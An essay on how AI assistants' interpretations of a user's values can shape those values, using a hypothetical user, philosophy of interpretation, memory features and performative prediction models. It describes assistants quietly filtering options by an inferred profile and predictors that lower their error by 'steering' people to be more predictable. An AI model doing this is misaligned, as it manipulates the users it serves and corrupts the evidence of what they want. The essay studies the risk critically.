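# AI interpreters that reshape the values they interpret

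## What it means for an AI's reading of your values to change them

An AI assistant that works for someone over months has to form some view of what that person values. That view is a *reading*, whether it is stored in a written profile or exists only as a pattern in what the assistant recommends. A reading can be right or wrong. If the assistant tells the user its reading, or uses it to pick options, the user may also come to think and choose differently, and the assistant will then be serving values it helped to shape.

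The *principal* is the person an AI system is meant to serve. A *value* is something a person treats as worth wanting or living by, such as independence, security or loyalty. A *preference* is narrower and usually shorter-lived. It ranks one option over another, as when someone prefers a fixed-rate mortgage to a variable one. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between what a person deems important and what a person selects. Other writers use "preference" for the whole range. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses it for four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, which is one reason a list of someone's choices is a poor list of their values.

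### Ana and her assistant

In a hypothetical case, Ana rates independence 5 on a values questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6. Over the following months, she talks to her AI assistant mostly about her mortgage and pension. From those chats, the assistant infers a 2 for independence and tells her that security matters more to her.

Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month and fill in a 57-item values questionnaire. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats. One participant gave a 5 for the importance of the country being secure and stable. The model gave a 2 because he never seemed to think about it, but the subject had simply not come up in the chats. When he saw the model's reasoning, he appeared to give way: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues call this automation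 bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output. That may be right, but his remark would also make sense if he had chosen 5 because it seemed the proper answer and had just learned something about himself. The study measured how people perceived the readings and had no independent check on what they really valued, so its data can't show which explanation is correct.

Ana's case has the same ambiguity, and making progress on it requires distinguishing three ways a reading can relate to a value.

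### Evidence, cause and constitution

Suppose Ana had a settled ranking of independence and security before the assistant said anything. Then the 2 is evidence about that ranking, and the only question is how good the evidence is. It is often weak. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos. Woodward (2026) notes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume the user loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 language models and found that 35% to 49% of the claims each made about its users went beyond what the evidence supported. The rate rose from 27% on concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, to 59% on imaginative ones, such as describing the user's apartment.

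Ana's own 5 is also evidence, but it can be wrong. Some participants in the study by Yun and colleagues realized that they had misunderstood questions. One attributed her middling answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of a scale, and another said that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better. So the gap between 5 and 2 does not by itself show which number is wrong.

A reading can also *cause* a value to change. Suppose Ana hears the assistant's remark, starts to think of herself as cautious and turns down some freelance work she would once have jumped at. A year later, she sincerely rates independence 3. The assistant's description was *performative*, meaning that it changed the thing it described. A description can be performative whether or not it was accurate at the start. A reading that was badly wrong about Ana in January could be nearly right by December because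 she heard it. The change can also move her away from the reading. Ana might instead take offence, quit her job and end the year rating independence 6.

Saying that the remark caused the change means comparing the year Ana had with the year she would have had if the assistant had kept quiet. A before-and-after difference is not enough, because people's values also change when they have children, fall ill or get older. Still, it is plausible that a remark could have this effect. Kanwal and Tran collect research from psychology and economics in which how a question is framed is enough on its own to alter what people say they want, and in which people who have made a choice come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

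The last relation, *constitution*, is the hardest to understand. Here the reading is part of what makes something the person's value. The idea comes from interpretivism, a view in the philosophy of mind. Applied to values, it holds that the interpretation that makes best sense of what a person does, says and feels settles what that person values, and there is no further fact for it to get right or wrong. Interpretivists often explain "best" in terms of an ideal interpreter, an imagined observer who has all the evidence and makes no mistakes. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes a bold form of the view to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, on which our best judgements of someone's beliefs and desires cannot differ from the truth about them. Mölder, in *Belief*, defends a version on which interpretation has a constitutive role in having mental states at all. Both write about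 states such as belief and desire, and extending the view to values is a further step that philosophers dispute.

Ana's months of talk about the mortgage and the pension fit someone who wants security above all, but they fit equally well someone who values independence and wants to owe nothing to a bank or an employer as soon as she can manage it. If everything else about her is equally balanced, an interpretivist will say that it is not yet settled which she values more. Suppose the assistant then offers her the interpretation that she values security more, and she accepts it and uses it to explain her past choices and make plans. Any good interpretation of her now has to make sense of what she says and does in accepting it, and this may tip the balance toward security. If it does, the assistant's interpretation has helped to make security what she values more.

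The constitutive case is partly causal too, since the remark caused Ana to adopt a story. But she had no definite ranking until an interpretation supplied one, whereas in the causal case she already had a definite ranking and it changed. Interpretivism doesn't let the assistant make a ranking true just by announcing it. An assistant with a few months of chats about money is far from an ideal interpreter, and if Ana shrugs the remark off, it hasn't settled her ranking.

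The distinction matters for anyone who wants to fix a mistaken reading. If the reading is only evidence of the person's values, there is a right number to find. If it also causes those values to change, agreement between the reading and the person a year later is weak evidence that the reading was right, because the reading may have produced the agreement. If it helps constitute the person's values, there may have been no right number when the assistant spoke. The same remark can play more than one of these roles.

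### Two routes from a reading to a person

An assistant's reading of Ana's values can affect her in two ways. The assistant can *offer the reading back* by telling or showing her what it takes her values to be, or it can *act on the reading* by choosing, filtering or doing things for her based on it, whether or not she ever learns what it is. Both can contribute to *the loop*, the cycle in which a reading changes the principal's values or conduct, and the changed values or conduct become the evidence for the next reading.

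An assistant can start a feedback loop by telling a user how it interprets her values. Suppose Ana chats about her mortgage, and the assistant infers that she values security more than independence and tells her so. She recalls several cautious decisions she has made and is partly persuaded. Over the next few weeks, she asks about fixed rates and income insurance, but not about going freelance, as she had planned to. These new chats look more security-minded than the old ones, so the assistant becomes more confident in its inference.

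An assistant can act on its reading of a user's values without discussing them. Suppose Ana asks for job openings. Relying on the same 2, the assistant puts salaried posts with good pensions at the top of the list and leaves out contract work. Ana picks the best of what she sees, and the assistant counts her pick as a sign that she wants security, although the list offered nothing else. She may care about independence as much as before, but her record has started to look like that of someone who does not, and the assistant will draw on that record for the next shortlist. So the assistant's reading can shape her choices, and those choices can reinforce the reading, even if her values change only later or never.

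Ana can argue with the assistant's reading of her values when the assistant states it, but not when the assistant only uses it to filter a shortlist. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou point out that an assistant acting for someone is part of the context in which that person acts. They think the user should be able to recognize the assistant's actions as things the user would or could have done. Ana's shortlist would easily pass that test because anyone might have drawn it up for a woman with a mortgage, so she would be slow to notice what it left out.

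This complicates the idea of an *alignment target*, the standard an AI system's conduct must meet for the system to be called aligned. Kanwal and Tran observe that most work on alignment treats people's preferences as fixed targets for a system to infer and satisfy. But a system that shapes those preferences helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. After a year of the loop, Ana may well say that she wants security and that her assistant is excellent at providing it, but her satisfaction would look the same whether the assistant had understood what she wanted or changed it.

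### Assistants that already keep profiles

This problem is pressing because the main assistants no longer forget everything at the end of each chat. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry memory between sessions, usually by adding stored memories about the user to the model's input when a conversation starts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a tightening connection between observation, adaptation and renewed influence. This loop can run without the underlying model learning anything new. An assistant can adapt to its user within a single conversation, and persistent memory, where available, can extend the process over many.

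OpenAI's current system builds a profile of the user without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many past chats to do this, and Thurrott dates the rollout to June 4, 2026. The user can review the profile on a summary page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the page may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. In one of the company's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore around wildlife, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners, ranks the crowded food halls last and advises against the beach resort. The example involves preferences more than values, and the plan may suit the traveller very well. But like the shortlist in Ana's case, on a smaller scale, it leaves a traveller who follows it with less chance of finding out that she likes crowded food halls.

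Anthropic has made a similar change. Since July 10, 2026, Claude has kept its memory as separate entries that it reads and updates during a conversation (Anthropic release notes, 2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory is on by default for personal plans, that users can read and edit every entry, and that religion, politics, health and similar subjects are left out unless the user opts in. Conversations about mortgages and pensions would probably not count as sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude Cowork, which carries out tasks for the user, shares one memory with chat. Corrections and uncorrected errors therefore carry over between the two.

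The clearest example of an AI offering users its reading of them is a feature launched on July 9 and announced in Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). The feature shows users a summary of their habits with Claude, and may remark, for instance, that someone hands over tasks only after settling the strategy alone. It also occasionally asks what they would like to keep doing themselves. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* says the feature aims to "reflect your patterns back without judgment" so that users can decide what to change, and warns that the summary may contain inaccuracies. A remark about how someone delegates describes a habit, but it comes close to describing how much they value independence.

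Google's Personal Intelligence, which launched in beta in January 2026, is off until the user connects an app. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) openly acknowledges its faults. Gemini may infer that a user likes heavy metal from tickets they bought for their brother, rely on one inferred interest where it isn't relevant, or suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. The last fault is the most worrying here, because correcting the system is the obvious way for a user to interrupt the loop.

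The companies' pages establish that the machinery exists. They do not report whether it has changed what anyone values. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier research in which personalized systems shaped their users' preferences and values over time instead of adapting to them, so the possibility deserves more than a shrug. Someone who has to build or audit an assistant like Ana's faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

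1. How far to treat Ana's values as facts that were there before any reading, and how far as something that interpretation helps to settle.
2. Where the loop will come to rest if it keeps running, and whether it would rest somewhere else had the assistant started from a different reading.
3. How much to conclude from experiments in which researchers showed people a reading of themselves, sometimes a false one.
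4. Whether telling Ana about security was clarification, meaning help that lets her see or settle what she values by means she could inspect and accept, or manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits her judgement.
5. Which Ana the assistant should answer to: the one who wrote 5, the one who now says 3, or the one she would endorse after thinking it over.
6. How to word a reading, when to keep it back, and how much to do on the strength of it without asking.
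7. What to measure, and against what comparison, to find out whether the assistant has changed her values.

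## Deciding how far a value depends on how it is interpreted

A builder has to decide what the 2 for independence in Ana's profile is an estimate of. Ana may have ranked independence and security all along, in which case the assistant has measured her ranking, well or badly. Or she may have had no ranking until somebody asked. Interpretivism complicates both answers because it holds that the best interpretation of Ana determines how she ranks the two values.

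### Values that exist before anyone reads them

On the *detection view*, Ana's values exist before anyone reads them, and a reading only detects them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a view of this kind about belief, though he accepts it only in part. On that view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus. Outsiders can make good guesses, but the answer depends on what is inside her, and a good enough physiology could in principle show that those guesses are wrong. The detection view treats Ana's ranking of values the same way.

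Much alignment research uses methods like inverse reinforcement learning. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, an algorithm takes observations of people's behavior and estimates a hidden reward function, a numerical measure of how much they want each outcome.

The view is quite plausible, because people discover what they value, sometimes with a shock. Ana might realize at fifty that she never cared much about independence and had picked up the word from her father, and "realize" seems the right verb. It is hard to see how she could have been wrong about her values for thirty years unless there was a fact about what they were.

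Choices reveal values only in combination with beliefs. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) describes a climber who wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy to climb but may not offer the view, while the other is hard but certain to offer it. Suppose the best outcome for the climber is seeing the valley from the easy mountain, the worst is climbing that mountain and not seeing it, and climbing the hard mountain is exactly halfway between. The climber will then choose the easy mountain whenever it seems more likely than not to offer the view. Someone who knows how much the climber wants each outcome can infer from the choice what the climber expects, but someone who knows neither the wants nor the expectations can't infer either from this choice alone.

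Suppose Ana turns down a freelance contract. Let successful freelancing be worth 1 to her, failed freelancing 0, and keeping her salaried job *s*. If she puts the chance of success at *p*, the contract is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so she should refuse it when *p* is less than *s*. She might refuse because she likes the safety of her job (*s* = 0.8), even though she thinks she would probably succeed (*p* = 0.6). Or she might want to leave her job (*s* = 0.4) but think she would probably fail (*p* = 0.3). Her refusal fits both explanations, but if someone convinced her that the chance of success was 0.7, she would still refuse in the first case and would accept in the second.

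Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem gets worse when people may also reason badly. An observer cannot use behaviour alone to separate what someone wants from how poorly they pursue it, and favouring the simplest explanation does not help, so an algorithm has to start with assumptions about how people reason or what they are likely to want. This result is compatible with the detection view, since real facts can be very hard to find.

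### Preferences that the question helps to make

A more direct challenge comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. People compared two bets of similar expected value, one with a good chance of winning a little and one with a small chance of winning a lot. Many chose the likely win but then put a higher price on the long shot. If both answers had come from a stored ranking, the answers should have agreed. The usual explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. Slovic later described preferences as *constructed*, meaning that people often form them when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

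Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking someone about a preference affects how that preference forms. If they are right, an assistant could not ask Ana what she wants without influencing what she wants.

Values differ from bets, though. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe abstract values as relatively persistent, and they report that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. So Ana's concern for security will probably survive a change of wording. But she may never have decided how to trade security against independence, such as how much pension she would give up to work for herself, because until now nobody has offered her that choice. Rating the importance of independence on a questionnaire would not require her to consider the trade either.

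### Interpretivism about values

Davidson's 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation" set out a theory of interpretation that dealt mainly with belief and meaning, and his essays in *Problems of Rationality* extend it to values. He imagines an interpreter who begins without knowing a person's language, beliefs or desires, and who can observe only which of her sentences she would rather have true. If her preferences form a coherent enough pattern, the interpreter can work out from them how strongly she believes each sentence and how much she wants it to be true. The interpreter then looks for what prompts her beliefs. A sentence that she becomes confident of whenever it rains nearby probably means that it is raining. The interpreter identifies her beliefs, desires and meanings together at the end, because evidence about any one depends on assumptions about the others.

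The procedure works only if the interpreter finds the person largely rational and assumes she shares many of the interpreter's basic beliefs and values. Davidson calls this the *principle of charity*. He thinks that without a lot of common ground, the interpreter could not even identify what the two disagreed about.

Davidson accepts that interpreters read their own values into other people to some degree. He replies that this would be a distortion only if we had some other concept of what desires are really like to compare the interpretation with, and he thinks we have none. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that nothing Davidson says about interpretation supports the view of the mind he starts from. The objection has force because it may be true both that nobody can understand Ana without charity and that her values are facts which charity sometimes gets wrong. This matters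 in practice for an AI assistant. If its sense of what people usually want comes from text by and about other people, it may attribute common values to Ana even when hers are unusual.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what he would do in circumstances that never arise, and asks how they determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Two of his six constraints matter most for values. One requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reason to act as he does. The other is a principle of charity that allows Karl's desires to differ from ours. It requires that some common set of basic values yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. This holds only approximately, since Karl's upbringing may have changed his basic values too.

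Lewis treats the interpreter as an optional way of dramatizing the problem, which is why Byrne denies that Lewis is an interpretivist. In Ana's case, Davidson and Lewis differ less than this suggests, because both hold that her values depend on which overall account of her fits best.

Dennett's version is closest to what a prediction system does. His *intentional strategy* is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs. The pattern in the behaviour is objective, but only someone who adopts the strategy can see it.

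### What an assistant's own reading can do

Even for an interpretivist, the assistant's 2 is not correct just because the assistant arrived at it. Byrne tests interpretivism with a formula on which a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would be disposed to attribute that belief to her. Applied to rankings of values, the formula means that Ana puts security above independence if and only if such an interpreter would say so. The assistant's opinion is not part of this condition. Byrne also rules out defining the ideal interpreter as whoever gets the answer right, because that would make the formula true of everything and therefore uninformative. Under the formula, the interpreter's judgement and the person's belief always go together, but he points out that this does not mean the judgement *makes* her believe something. The claim that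 interpretation helps constitute Ana's values is therefore stronger than the formula and needs a separate argument.

Lewis's version supports the same conclusion, because Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed or desired. Two Anas could be physically identical and have the same history, while one's assistant has stored a 2 for independence and the other's a 5, and neither assistant has yet used the number. On Lewis's assumption, both Anas value the same things. A reading can change what Ana values only by changing Ana herself, whether in what she does, how she explains it, or what she would do if things were different.

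Byrne imagines one kind of ideal interpreter as an invisible onlooker who watches through hidden cameras and applies our ordinary ways of interpreting people without making mistakes. This onlooker never tells the subject anything, but Ana's assistant talks to her every day, so the onlooker would have to take the assistant into account.

Some interpretivists do without the ideal interpreter. Mölder, in *Mind Re-ascribed*, argues against using one to explain what makes ascriptions of mental states correct. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, describes interpretivism about belief as the view that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people attribute beliefs by many standards, and that interpretivists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between one interpreter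 and another. If the same holds for values, Ana's assistant and her sister could disagree about what she values and both be right, one by the standards of financial planning and the other by those of family life.

That gives real interpreters more authority than Davidson would, though the word "aptly" still excludes readings as poorly supported as the assistant's 2.

### Two readings that fit Ana equally well

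An assistant's reading of a person's values can matter most when the evidence supports different readings equally well. Suppose Ana has made four decisions this year, and two readings explain all of them.

| What Ana did | If security comes first | If independence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Took a fixed-rate mortgage | She wants payments that can't jump | She wants no lender able to upset her plans |
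| Made early repayments | She wants a home nobody can take away | She wants to owe nobody anything |
| Paid extra into her pension | She fears being poor in old age | She wants to stop needing an employer |
| Turned down a freelance contract | She dislikes the risk | She wants to go, but doubts that clients would come |

Ties like this arise easily when an interpreter has seen only a few choices. The assistant has seen four, but an ideal interpreter would also know what Ana would do if someone convinced her that freelancing had a 0.7 chance of success. If she would accept, independence probably comes first, and the tie resulted only from gaps in the assistant's records.

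A real tie requires Ana's dispositions to be divided as well. Suppose that when people describe the contract as leaving a safe job, she weighs her salary at 0.8 and would refuse. When they describe it as working for herself, she weighs her salary at 0.4 and would accept. Both descriptions are accurate. No single value of *s* fits her, for much the same reason that no single ranking fitted the people who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. An interpreter can treat her refusals as the pattern and her acceptances as noise, or the reverse, and neither interpretation is better overall.

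Dennett describes a case with the same structure in *Real Patterns*. Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and both predict her behavior well over the long run. They sometimes disagree about what she will do next, even about whether she will kill herself. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and there may be nothing in the record of their predictions that would help either of them improve. Dennett uses the case against Davidson, who compares equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett's picture suits Ana better because converting a temperature loses nothing, while an assistant that changes its reading of Ana may add contract work to her shortlist or remove it.

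Lewis was more reluctant to admit ties. In 1974, he accepted that a person's attitudes can be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several compromises fit them about equally well. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Ana's tie is the kind he allowed, because each reading has to discount half of what she is disposed to do. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says that when the best schemes of interpretation tie, a person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the schemes conflict. So Ana definitely values security and independence, but which she values more is indeterminate.

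### What changes when Ana accepts one of them

The assistant now tells Ana that security matters more to her. She thinks it over and agrees. Her four decisions have not changed, so something new must break the tie. Several philosophers have described what that might be.

Charles Taylor's essay "What Is Human Agency?" is about *strong evaluation*, which means judging desires by their worth, for example as noble or petty, and not just by their strength. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats it as Taylor's central concept. Taylor thinks that these judgements often begin half-formed, and that putting them into words shapes what the words describe. He imagines a man fighting his urge to overeat who stops seeing the struggle as a matter of dignity and comes to see it as a matter of getting more or less satisfaction. This changes the man's experience of the struggle itself.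 In "Self-Interpreting Animals", Taylor argues that our emotions, too, depend partly on how we understand them.

Taylor still thinks that a self-description can be wrong, since people can describe themselves shallowly or deceive themselves. A description can change a half-formed concern and still be right or wrong about it, because the concern may fit only a few descriptions. If the assistant told Ana that she loved thrift for its own sake, that would not explain why she checks her mortgage balance at midnight. Either "security" or "independence" would explain it, and the word she settles on will probably change what she notices about her worry.

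Agreeing with a description may still not be enough. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) discusses a patient in analysis who concludes from the evidence that she must feel betrayed by someone. When she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she may answer no. She knows about her feeling only as an outsider would. Usually people learn their attitude by thinking about its object. Ana would ask herself whether a steady income is worth more than working for herself, and by answering she would make up her mind. Moran calls the result an *avowal*, which commits her in a way that a finding about herself does not.

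A score from an assistant can lead Ana to know about herself only as an outsider would. She could believe the score of 2 as she would believe a cholesterol result, and remain just as divided. She might also agree without much thought. In experiments on choice blindness, people have defended answers they never gave, so quick agreement from Ana is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Saying a thing aloud can also make it more definite. Dennett observes in *True Believers* that people often have to say what they want in order to get it, and that their words tend to be more specific than the original want. Someone who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy then has an interest in getting exactly that, because they asked for it. Similarly, Ana's vague unease about money could harden into "security comes first" once she has said so to her partner.

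Her partner may then hold her to it. Victoria McGeer, in "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007), argues that attributing attitudes to people is partly a way of regulating them. We expect one another to act in line with our stated beliefs and wants, and we adjust when we don't. Tadeusz Zawidzki goes further in *Mindshaping* (2013), arguing that our skill at reading minds depends on practices such as imitation, teaching and enforcing norms, which make people alike enough to be predictable. When Ana lingers over an advertisement for contract work, her partner might say, "I thought you wanted security." An assistant with a memory can give the same reminder whenever the subject comes up.

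Ian Hacking's *looping effects* concern kinds of people more than individuals. In his work on diagnoses such as multiple personality, he argued that people change in response to how experts classify them. Some come to fit the description and others resist it, and the experts then have to revise the classification. This would apply to Ana if a company sorted its users into types and "security-first saver" became a recognized kind of person, with its own advice and products. But Hacking's cases involve institutions treating people differently for years, so these cases are poor evidence about the effect of a single remark.

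Suppose that some of these processes do affect Ana. She avows the ranking, plans around it and comes to weigh her salary at 0.8 however people describe the contract. To keep the independence reading, an interpreter would now have to discount her plans, her explanations and her refusals under both descriptions. The two readings are no longer tied, and an ideal interpreter would say that she puts security first. Her later ranking doesn't make the assistant's earlier statement correct. In his postscripts, Lewis says that a scheme of interpretation assigns attitudes according to a person's total physical state at the time, so on his account Ana's ranking was still unsettled when the assistant spoke. If the assistant had said "independence", the same processes might have settled her ranking the other way.

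### The detection view's reply

A defender of the detection view can accept every step of this story and deny that anything unusual happened. Ana had divided dispositions before the remark and a ranking after it, and the remark was one of the causes. Friends, books and job losses cause such changes too. The defender only has to claim that a person can lack a ranking and later acquire one, and that there is something to detect at each point, even if it is a muddle. This doesn't require interpretation to *constitute* a value.

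The model that Kanwal and Tran propose shows how far this reply can go. They write

(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ),

where *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences, *b* her beliefs, *a* what the AI does and *m* how it presents information or asks questions. The formula gives the probability of each combination of world, preferences and beliefs at the next moment, given everything at the present one. Although *θ* can change, Kanwal and Tran still treat it as a hidden variable that the system has to infer. At each moment there is something to detect, and the AI's actions help determine what there will be to detect next. They also allow *θ* to be a distribution over rankings, which leaves room for a divided Ana.

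The reply mostly succeeds. Every change in Ana's story has an ordinary cause, and the arguments of Moran, McGeer, Zawidzki and Hacking do not depend on interpretivism. Taylor would resist, since he thinks that what Ana cares about is partly a matter of how she describes it. But anyone who gives the reply must accept that there may have been no ranking for the assistant to find. It remains disputed whether something deeper, perhaps in Ana's brain, could show that one description of the contract brought out her real ranking while the other distorted it. Defenders of detection can hope so, but Davidson would say that we have no concept of a "real" ranking apart from the best interpretation. Nothing Ana says to an assistant could prove either side right.

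Few people in AI alignment have taken up this dispute. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) comes closest to applying interpretivism to human values. Ku imagines an AI with a complete causal model of a person's brain. The AI would attribute to the person the decision procedure that matches how her brain works, summarizes her behaviour compactly and is as charitable to her as possible. It would then work out her values from that procedure. This takes unlimited computing power, so the proposal, much like Lewis's, is a theory of what the right answer would be and not a practical method for finding it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* also applies Dennett's ideas to AI alignment, but to the question of what makes a system an agent. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values are malleable and that AI systems should neither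 cause illegitimate changes in them nor prevent legitimate ones. That argument works equally well whether values are hidden facts or products of interpretation.

### What a builder should do differently

For people building the software, the dispute matters most in deciding how to represent uncertainty. If Ana has a hidden ranking, "50 per cent likely that security comes first" expresses ignorance of it, and good questions should move the figure towards 0 or 100. If her ranking is unsettled, there is no existing fact to assign a probability to, and further questions will either produce answers that change with the wording or push her into making up her mind. A system that treats the answers it pushed her into as evidence of an existing ranking will record growing accuracy while it is helping to make the decision.

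A profile therefore needs to mark *unsettled* rankings differently from *unknown* ones. Asking about the same trade-off in several ways, without revealing the current interpretation, can help distinguish the two. Consistent answers suggest a settled ranking that the assistant had not yet learned, while answers that vary suggest an unsettled one, although badly written questions could also make answers vary.

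Lewis describes two ways of talking about someone whose best interpretations conflict. The cautious way credits them only with what all the interpretations agree on, and the daring way credits them with everything that any interpretation assigns. The cautious way is easy to implement in software. On both readings, Ana favours paying off the mortgage, so the assistant can help with that. The readings differ on contract work, so the assistant should not rely on either one to hide those jobs. The daring way would have Ana put security above independence and also independence above security, which would not help anyone draw up a shortlist.

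Builders can make two mistakes, one worse than the other. If they treat an unsettled ranking as settled, the assistant will present a decision it influenced as a discovery about Ana. If they treat a settled ranking as unsettled, the product has an excuse to fill in a ranking Ana already had. Months of chats about money can't show that her ranking is unsettled, so the profile should list it as "unknown" until there is much better evidence.

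## Working out where the loop between reading and values settles

Ana's assistant keeps revising its estimate of 2 for how much she values independence, using words and actions of hers that it has already influenced. If the revisions shrink and eventually stop, the estimate and her values have settled, perhaps at her original 5, at the assistant's 2, or somewhere in between. Simple models can show what determines where they settle, but not how strongly a real assistant would influence a real person.

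### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default will charge her more interest, and the extra interest makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that affect their own targets.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, retells an argument that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, made about such predictions in 1954. If an outcome always lies between 0 and 1, and a small change in the published forecast never makes it jump, then at least one forecast will come true after people have heard it. This is because, on a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where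 the two are equal. So if Ana's answer on the questionnaire varies smoothly with what the assistant tells her, there is at least one number between 1 and 6 that she would agree with after hearing it. The argument doesn't show that any such number describes her well.

Perdomo and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of models that learn from data. Write *θ* for the settings of a predictive model, D(*θ*) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and Risk(*θ*, D) for the model's average error on data D. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own use brings about:

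PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)).

A model *θ*ₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that *θ*ₛ brings about:

Risk(*θ*ₛ, D(*θ*ₛ)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*ₛ)) for every *θ*.

A model *θ*ₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower performative risk after having its own effect on people:

Risk(*θ*ₒ, D(*θ*ₒ)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) for every *θ*.

A developer can check stability with the data they already have, by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to check, because it depends on how people would have responded to models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data counts against it even though a better model may exist.

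Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models can differ, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.25*θ* and the model predicts 0.5 + *θ*. The stable model has *θ* = 0.133 and correctly predicts a 63.3% chance of heads. If the developer measures squared error, the optimal model has *θ* = 0.2. It predicts a 70% chance of heads when the actual chance is 65%, but its average error is slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in contrast to learning. An assistant that aimed only to predict Ana's choices could likewise reduce its error by making her more predictable.

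Most developers don't look for the optimal model. They retrain on recent data, deploy the result and retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, *β* limits how fast the slope of the error function changes as the data or the model change, and *γ* is the least amount by which the error function curves upward. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that product is below 1. Without such a limit, retraining can go on forever. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained model then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

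### One person and one number

Loan defaults are outcomes, not values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, extends the idea to the preferences and values by which people judge an AI system, and calls the result *performative target shift*. The simplest version has one person and one number. Let *v*₀ be how much Ana values independence when the assistant says nothing, *m* the assistant's reading, and *v*(*m*) how much she values independence after the reading has had its effect:

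*v*(*m*) = *v*₀ + *e*(*m* − *v*₀).

The number *e* is the share of the assistant's error that Ana takes on. If *v*₀ is 5, *m* is 2 and *e* is 0.5, she moves halfway, to 3.5.

A reading is self-consistent if it is true of Ana after she has responded to it, so that *m* = *v*(*m*). Subtracting *v*₀ from both sides gives *m* − *v*₀ = *e*(*m* − *v*₀), or (1 − *e*)(*m* − *v*₀) = 0. If *e* is below 1, the only solution is *m* = *v*₀, the reading that was right at the start. If *e* equals 1, every reading is self-consistent, so the assistant could say 2, 4 or 6 and be right each time.

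If the assistant sets each new reading equal to Ana's latest value, its error is multiplied by *e* in every round. If the assistant minimises squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, and the condition for convergence becomes that *e* lies between −1 and 1.

| *e* | How Ana responds | First four readings | Where they end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | Takes offence and moves the other way | 2, 6, 4.67, 5.11 | 5 |
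| 0.5 | Moves halfway | 2, 3.5, 4.25, 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.9 | Moves most of the way | 2, 2.3, 2.57, 2.81 | 5, slowly |
| 1 | Adopts any reading | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | Overshoots | 2, 1.4, 1, 1 | 1, the bottom of the scale |

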